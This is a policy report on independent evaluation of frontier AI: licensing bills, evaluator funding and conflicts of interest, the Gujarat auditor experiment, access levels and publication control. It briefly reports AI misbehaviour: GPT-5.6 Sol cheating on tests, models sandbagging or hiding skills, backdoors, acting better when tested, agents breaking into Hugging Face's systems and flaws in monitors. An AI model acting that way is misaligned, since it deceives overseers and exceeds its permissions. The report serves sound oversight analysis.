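Representatives from both parties introduced the bill in July 2026. They wanted one national standard instead of different rules in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft had met resistance, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

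The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters cared about AI but that the shape of any legislation was still unclear on 1 December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Can anyone license a method that doesn't work yet?

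The most basic objection to licensing is that evaluation is too immature. Holding a licence wouldn't have helped METR decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example. If a regulator had made one method compulsory, every assessor might now be repeating the same mistake.

Supporters reply that licensing can begin with what people can already check, such as an assessor's expertise, security and record-keeping. Kalkar and colleagues would add requirements as researchers validate more methods, and would make assessors say when no reliable method exists. They also suggest secretly testing evaluators by mixing simulated cases into their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do.

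Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and explain how it would keep them current, so the law itself would not prescribe technical methods. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if its benchmarks became obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this approach because AI capabilities and best practices change.

Somebody in government would still have to judge whether an IVO's plan was any good. The bill gives this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. If the office can't hire experts, it may approve thorough-looking plans without being able to tell whether their tests work.

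### Finding enough qualified people

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there are few qualified evaluators and that many have worked for frontier developers or still do contract work for them. This makes it hard to demand both expertise and independence. Koivula and Tlaie add that people who leave AI companies often hold shares they can't sell for some time. A rule that excluded all of them would remove some of the best candidates.

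The severity of the shortage depends on what the law covers. If each of the five very large developers needs two assessments a year, and each assessment takes ten people three months, the work would require 25 full-time assessors. That seems manageable, since the UK AI Security Institute alone has several times as many technical staff. But Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to assess risky uses of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. There could be thousands of these uses, and assessing each one would require people who understand the setting as well as the technology.

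A fund could help to train assessors. The $6 million for shared methods and training in the earlier example would support 30 people at $200,000 each, if the administrator spent it all on them. But training takes years, and a legal duty that starts before enough assessors are ready will lead to rushed work. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, and the federal bill would allow one year. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* says that under the bill the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there were enough IVOs, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

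### Licences and established firms

Licensing can shield the first licensed firms from competition. Applications and secure offices cost money, and a large consultancy can afford them more easily than six researchers at a university. Established firms may then ask for stricter entry rules and justify them on grounds of quality.

Under AB 1405, licensed accountants and accounting firms can get an exemption from certain reporting and independence rules if they meet other conditions. This makes sense because the state's accountancy board already regulates them, but it may make entry easier for accounting firms than for AI specialists who aren't accountants.

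AI developers could also influence the rules. SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups, along with safety experts. The engineers would bring useful knowledge, but their employers would benefit from criteria that their own models can easily meet.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest several protections for newcomers. A small IVO could document its methods and conflicts of interest without hiring a compliance department, and specialists could bid together with one organisation in charge. The fund would also offer grants to newcomers. These measures would probably help, but they depend on how the administrator chooses between bidders. If it always prefers experienced ones, newcomers will never gain the experience they need to win.

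### What a certificate would promise

A certificate can inspire more confidence than the tests behind it justify. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bought top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors trusted those ratings. The US government had officially designated the rating agencies, which may have made their ratings more convincing.

An AI company could pass an Illinois audit with a weak safety framework. If the framework says only that the company "may consider" pausing development after a bad test result, the company complies whether or not it pauses. The auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance, and a customer could easily take that to mean the model is safe.

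Assurance levels are one answer, because they show readers how far to trust a result. Kalkar and colleagues would also require a public statement of what the IVO tested, what it left out and which version and use the finding covers. California's agency must state that publishing its criteria doesn't mean the state recommends any AI system. Few customers are likely to read such statements closely, but insurers and government buyers have a reason to.

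The FRONTIER Act goes further and would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk adequately. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a strong reason not to approve a model they doubt. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it harder for the developer to see which ones are urgent.

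## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

A common fund is meant to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators, but people in the field disagree about how much harm such payments do. METR refuses them. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in credits for its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result.

OpenAI's rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but it doesn't cover future contracts. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator earns $1 million per test, and the developer rehires 90% of evaluators after a favourable report and 60% after an unfavourable one. The fee is the same whatever the report concludes, yet an unfavourable report lowers the evaluator's expected future income by $300,000. A developer could produce this effect unintentionally by preferring evaluators it finds easy to work with.

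Refusing developers' money can also make an evaluation less reliable, because even an independent evaluator needs enough money to test properly. OpenAI argues that assessors need stable funding, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks they need a viable business model.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

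The best evidence on this question comes from a two-year field experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. A plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

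These safeguards didn't work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. This suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

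- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to use them.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

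Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, as the table shows.

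| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

If plants had been keeping their pollution just within the legal limit, the rechecks would have shown the same cluster. They showed no such cluster, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the changed incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

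Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, so those plants had little reason to clean up.

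The researchers also tested a simpler reform, more frequent government inspections. According to preliminary results in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty. More AI evaluations might likewise achieve little if nobody has to act on the results.

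### What carries over to AI

The basic conflict is the same when an AI developer chooses and pays its evaluator. But the experiment doesn't show that paying evaluators from a central pool would be enough to resolve it, because the researchers introduced the changes together and couldn't measure each one's effect separately.

Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if a pool paid the fee. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. The study comes closest to isolating the effect of a single change with the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for existing trends. The researchers didn't randomize its timing, so this evidence is weaker than the main results.

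A common fund that paid evaluators but let developers choose them would therefore copy only part of what worked in Gujarat. The new system there also paid auditors nearly twice the usual price, which supports OpenAI's point that evaluators need enough money to do the work.

Rechecking AI evaluations would be harder. Two engineers who measure smoke from the same boiler should get similar readings, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated cheating. A second evaluator can easily check a benchmark score if the first recorded the model version and settings, but can't check in the same way whether METR was right that the model wouldn't fully automate AI research. Rechecks would therefore catch invented scores much more reliably than generous interpretations.

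Random assignment also works best with many auditors and clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while AI has only a few qualified evaluators and about five very large developers. An evaluator may need months to understand one developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. These would save time but also give the evaluator and the developer longer to become friendly.

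Gujarat's regulator was also powerful. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at about 10% of the plants, so a plant that expected an honest report had good reason to reduce its pollution. But an AI developer that receives a bad report under a voluntary agreement can often ignore it.

Nobody has found AI evaluators inventing results on anything like the scale seen in Gujarat. Many work for non-profits and chose the job because they worry about AI, so the 80% reduction is a poor guide to how much a common fund would improve their reports. The experiment is better evidence that certificates and rotation rules can fail when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

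### When bond issuers started to pay

A change in the credit-rating business gives more direct evidence on whether it matters who pays. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change in 1970, according to the researchers' summary of their study of the switch, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011).

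*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Comparing ratings of the same bond helps to rule out other explanations, such as a change in the economy, which should have affected both agencies.

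S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, as one would expect if payment had influenced the ratings. An AI evaluator might likewise be reliable on routine tests but face more pressure when a large contract or important product launch depends on the result.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after rating agencies started charging issuers, they became better and faster at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid agencies, possibly because paying clients shared more information. If so, AI developers, which control most of the information an evaluator needs, might also share more with evaluators they pay. A law requiring developers to give evaluators access would provide this benefit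 without the payment.

Other payers can influence ratings too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors may favour their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a doubtful rating. An insurer, a government or a foundation that pays for an AI evaluation may also prefer a particular answer.

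### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for the development of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch didn't mention this when it published FrontierMath in November 2024. It disclosed the funding that December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on it. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors.

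OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch held back some material to check results independently. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company that has seen a test can learn which kinds of problem to train its model on, which gives it an advantage over competitors without access even if it never uses the exact questions.

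When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in 2025, the model scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had misused the problems, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the problem set. But readers who had learned late about the funding and the access had more reason to suspect the original score.

Epoch AI has become more open since then. Its *Funders* web page lists OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, later work with OpenAI that includes a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch also promises there to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

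### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, to lead the work of its first embedded evaluators. The evaluators will test Anthropic's models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which is 20 times CAISI's annual budget.

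Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is paying now because it considers the work urgent and no such system exists yet. This is reasonable, since a common fund could take years to set up. But a temporary arrangement of this size may create an industry of companies with an interest in keeping it.

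Accenture has a conflict of interest besides the fee. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help clients use Anthropic's Claude models, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, the report could hurt Accenture's sales. A common fund could replace the evaluation fee, but Accenture would still have this reason to avoid bad news about Claude.

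On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports three of their minimum conditions: AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to meet the ownership condition, and nothing public suggests its pay depends on its findings. But it is hard to see how Accenture meets the condition on other business.

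The letter's conditions don't forbid a developer from paying its evaluator. They are stricter than OpenAI's stated policy on payment, because they also cover ownership and other business, but less strict than METR's refusal of all company money. Similarly, Duflo and colleagues note that American law restricts the other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

Accenture has some protection against pressure. It is a large company with many other clients, so it could afford to lose the evaluation contract more easily than a small non-profit. Hiding a fault that later caused harm would also damage its reputation. These are sensible reasons to expect honest work, although Arthur Andersen was also a large firm with a reputation to protect, and it still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

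The agreement isn't exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements, and is discussing a trial with METR and other organisations in which they would use their own money. If Faculty and a self-funded evaluator examined the same model with the same access, readers could compare their reports. A more favourable report from Faculty wouldn't prove bias, because the two teams might use different methods, but consistently more favourable reports would be stronger evidence of it.

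### METR's money

METR shows that an evaluator can raise a lot of money without charging developers. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay out a commitment over several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but METR clearly has much more money than it used to.

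METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and most of the rest from philanthropy. METR is unusually well known, and few other evaluators could raise as much money.

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the new funding.

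### Free credits and future access

METR refuses payment but accepts free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*.

Free tokens for testing a company's unreleased model are hard to avoid, because they are part of the access and the company doesn't sell them to the public. Free tokens for ordinary programming are closer to a donation, since METR would otherwise have to buy them. At the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, an evaluator that used 400 billion tokens a year for everyday work would receive a gift worth $2 million a year. An evaluator with METR's funding could buy its everyday tokens and accept free ones only for testing models it can't get otherwise.

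The hope of future access may influence evaluators more than free tokens do. An evaluator can replace a lost fee with a grant, but no donor can give it access to the next unreleased model. This pressure affects METR and public institutes as much as paid consultants. METR has still published unwelcome findings. In 2026 it reported new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. This is encouraging, though readers can't see whether an evaluator has softened other findings or decided not to ask certain questions.

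Evaluators also rely on information from the developer's employees. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could learn less from OpenAI's staff, regardless of who pays for the evaluation.

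### People who change sides

Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names two recent recruits, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind. People like them know how developers train models and where problems are likely to be. They may also have friends at their old company or still own shares in it.

A complete ban on hiring former developer employees would worsen the shortage of evaluators. A more practical rule would make new recruits sell their shares as soon as they can and keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two. Moves from evaluators to developers may be harder to manage. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to impress it now, and AI companies can offer salaries that non-profits can't match. A waiting period would reduce the temptation, but it might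 put people off becoming evaluators.

### A few large donors

An evaluator that avoids company money often depends on a few donors instead. Epoch AI discloses the amounts of donations totaling about $50 million, and about 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving. These figures leave out commercial work and small donations. If Coefficient Giving stopped donating, Epoch would have to find another donor or take more work from companies.

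Donors may also have views about what evaluators should find. A foundation that gives money because it fears an AI catastrophe may be more interested in alarming results than in reassuring ones. This bias would be the opposite of a developer's, but readers would still need to allow for it.

Some critics suspect that METR's donors make it too friendly to Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund foundations that support METR.

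Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim but says Protos hasn't checked it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving said his organisation didn't receive the shares. Even if METR's donors did own Anthropic shares, this wouldn't show that they had influenced its findings, but it would be a good reason for METR to publish how much each large donor gives and for donors to disclose relevant investments.

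Evaluators can have investments of their own. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, arguing that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. That may be sound financial planning, but it gives Epoch a financial stake in an industry whose progress it measures.

### What disclosure can and cannot fix

Disclosure would have helped in the FrontierMath case. The mathematicians could have decided whether they wanted to write problems for OpenAI, and readers could have treated the o3 score with more caution from the start. But OpenAI would still have seen the problems, so Epoch also needed questions and solutions that OpenAI didn't have.

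A useful disclosure includes amounts. Epoch AI names its commercial clients but doesn't say how much each one paid, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI supplies 1% or 20% of its income. Evaluators could publish each developer's share of their income, the market value of any free credits, and any other business they do with the developer. They could also say who chose them, since Gujarat's plants had been choosing their own auditors.

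Even full disclosure may not change how evaluators behave. In Gujarat, the regulators, the auditors and the plants all knew that plants paid their auditors, and all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The auditors still filed false reports, and the regulator mostly gave those reports only a routine review. Knowing about the conflict led people to distrust the reports but didn't help them identify which plants were breaking the law.

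Readers of an AI evaluation would face the same difficulty. A hospital that knows Anthropic pays Faculty may be suspicious of a favourable report but can't tell how much to discount it. A second evaluation would help more. If a common fund paid for fifteen tests at $2 million each and repeated 20% of them, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the three repeats would cost $6 million.

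## How much access evaluators get, and who controls publication

A second evaluation adds little if both evaluators see only what the developer chose to show them. Developers decide what outside evaluators may see and, through contracts, often what they may publish. In 2026, AI companies and the people who test their models argued publicly over both kinds of control.

### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

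Europe's Code of Practice requires the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each level sets what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have.

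| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts, read answers and chains of thought, and test earlier checkpoints and versions without safeguards | Sensitive topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| 2 | Also train the model further, change how it picks its words, and see how probable each word was | Also how the company ran its internal tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 working days |
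| 3 | Also read and alter the model's internal calculations | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full reports of internal tests | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues call level 1 "black-box access", but it gives evaluators much more than an ordinary customer gets. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which included raw chains of thought and a "railfree" version, was roughly at this level.

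At level 1, evaluators can test whether a model does something dangerous when they ask it to. A success, such as writing a working attack, is strong evidence that the model has the skill. A failure could mean that the model lacks the skill, but it could also mean that the model refused, underperformed on purpose or needed a better prompt. When access is too shallow, the typical error is therefore a false negative, which means missing a danger that exists.

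Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who tries the prompt 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999¹⁰⁰), and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If customers sent the same prompt a million times, the model would give the dangerous answer about a thousand times.

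At level 2, evaluators can estimate such probabilities more directly. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer y with n tokens is

P(y) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after writing the first, and so on. An evaluator who can see these numbers can calculate the probability of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to turn up. The calculation covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can have many, so evaluators still have to try the prompt repeatedly. They just need fewer attempts for the same precision.

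Level 2 also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. If a model's score on a hacking test jumped from 10% to 60% after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, the model probably had most of the skill already and was refusing to use it or hiding it. An evaluator with level 1 access, who couldn't fine-tune the model, might have reported the 10% score.

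At level 3, evaluators can look for things that no prompt is likely to reveal, such as a "backdoor" trained into a model so that it misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase. Evaluators who can't guess the phrase may still find traces of the backdoor in the model's internal calculations. The evidence for these methods comes from models that anyone can download, and Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried the methods on a closed model. They think developers could offer level 2 immediately without much extra security risk, but treat level 3 as experimental.

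Shallow access can also produce false positives, in which evaluators overstate a danger. If they don't know that the finished product filters out certain requests, they may report a weakness that no customer could exploit. Too little time makes both kinds of error more likely and limits how much evaluators can learn from extra documents. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones in three weeks or less.

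Sometimes outsiders review a company's documents but don't run the test themselves. In 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if a criminal fine-tuned them. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, because few organisations beyond the large developers have the equipment to repeat such work. OpenAI says the reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, and it recorded which recommendations it had adopted. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but the reviewers have to trust that the company ran the test as described.

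### The security case for limits

An evaluator with deep access to a model is a tempting target for spies and thieves. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the problem, including AI company engineers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the risks into seven categories.

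An evaluator, or someone who has stolen an evaluator's password, could steal the model, tamper with it, learn to bypass its safeguards, or learn enough to reproduce its abilities elsewhere. In the worst case, someone could turn what was taken into a weapon. Evaluators could also expose secrets by accident, and their accounts might stay open after the work ends.

Some of these risks increase when evaluators get the kinds of access that make evaluations more accurate. Researchers have shown that the word probabilities evaluators see at level 2 can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

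Google, which would benefit from rules that protect developers' secrets, supported the study by Hurel and colleagues. But Hurel and colleagues match six types of access with the risks each one creates, so that developers can choose suitable protections instead of refusing evaluators access. They recommend familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access a task requires and ending it on a fixed date.

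These are mostly reasons to control how evaluators see sensitive material. A developer can let them query a model's internals through software that never releases the model itself, or make them work in its offices on its computers. Security also justifies removing some details from a published report, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard, but it doesn't justify letting a developer approve the conclusions.

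### The contract terms OpenAI published in 2025

OpenAI has outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements before it shows them confidential material. In November 2025 it published illustrative excerpts from these contracts. The excerpted terms let assessors use their results in research and academic publications if the use isn't commercial, it doesn't reveal confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing before publication.

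These conditions are much stricter than they first appear because "confidential information" includes unreleased models, all their output, and any work the assessor produced by using them. An assessor's own test scores for an unreleased model are therefore OpenAI's confidential information.

A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the proposed publication date, and the rule applies separately to each checkpoint, or saved version. If an assessor finds that an early checkpoint deceives users, and OpenAI then releases only a corrected version, the assessor still needs permission to publish the finding, even though the two versions are closely related.

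OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It points to reports published after such reviews, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on its o1 model by Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. These reports show that OpenAI does approve publications, but the clause doesn't limit refusals to those two grounds. Under another excerpt, some confidentiality duties end after two years, when the model in question will probably be obsolete, but this doesn't apply to trade secrets.

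The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an assessor who strictly followed this clause couldn't tell readers that OpenAI had the right to approve the report. OpenAI partly solved that problem by publishing the excerpts, and METR was able to describe its own terms in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But readers shouldn't have to depend on the developer's permission to learn how much control it had.

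### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Even level 3 access is mostly access to a model. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have prevented the break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

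Apollo gives three reasons why final testing has limits. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and the model could do serious harm in that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The break-in is still good evidence for its first two reasons.

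Evaluators who get on-site access can still face short deadlines. After the break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate on its premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days there and eventually six in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

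METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, also carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI employees and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has since fixed, though they hadn't verified the fixes.

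METR and Redwood had deep access, but the public learned little from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### September's promises and October's tensions

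On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators and committed his company to hosting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that both companies pledged employee-level access. Altman's own phrase was "employee-like access", which critics later quoted back to him.

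The AI researchers' letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), came six days later. Besides setting conditions on ownership and payment, it calls for evaluators to have as much access as a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. The only exceptions would protect data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

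Evaluators would have full editorial control under these conditions. A developer could remove material only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could also speak directly to the company's board. Companies would host several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagreed with one another or with company staff. Companies could not retaliate against evaluators, for example by suing them over unflattering findings.

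OpenAI published its own list four days after the letter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the list contains four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a flaw that a criminal could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

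At the end of September, Apollo Research proposed that embedded evaluators test specific claims by a developer and report the results publicly. In October, METR said that its researchers would ideally assess unreleased models with the same access to code and computer systems, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

A Reuters article in The Straits Times cites the agency's reporting that month that companies feared evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The risk is real, because a good evaluator will want to work with several developers. But the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions already let a company remove intellectual property from a report, so this fear doesn't explain why a company would need to control the rest of it.

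OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn. Two of them say they lost their jobs because of their contact with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Either way, the dismissals could hurt embedded evaluation more than ordinary testing, because embedded evaluators rely more on conversations with staff.

### What four assessors agreed with OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out common protocols for the pilots, including conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off" periods. A dash in the table marks a missing detail and does not mean that the agreement lacks the term.

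| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | — | — | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Models' internal workings during training | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then a review of monitoring | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
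| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | — | — | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance |
| Redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Reports due | Two public reports | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | — | A public report, and an unredacted version for a board committee |

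According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine whether training rewards OpenAI's models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo will also see relevant code, data and records from training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad.

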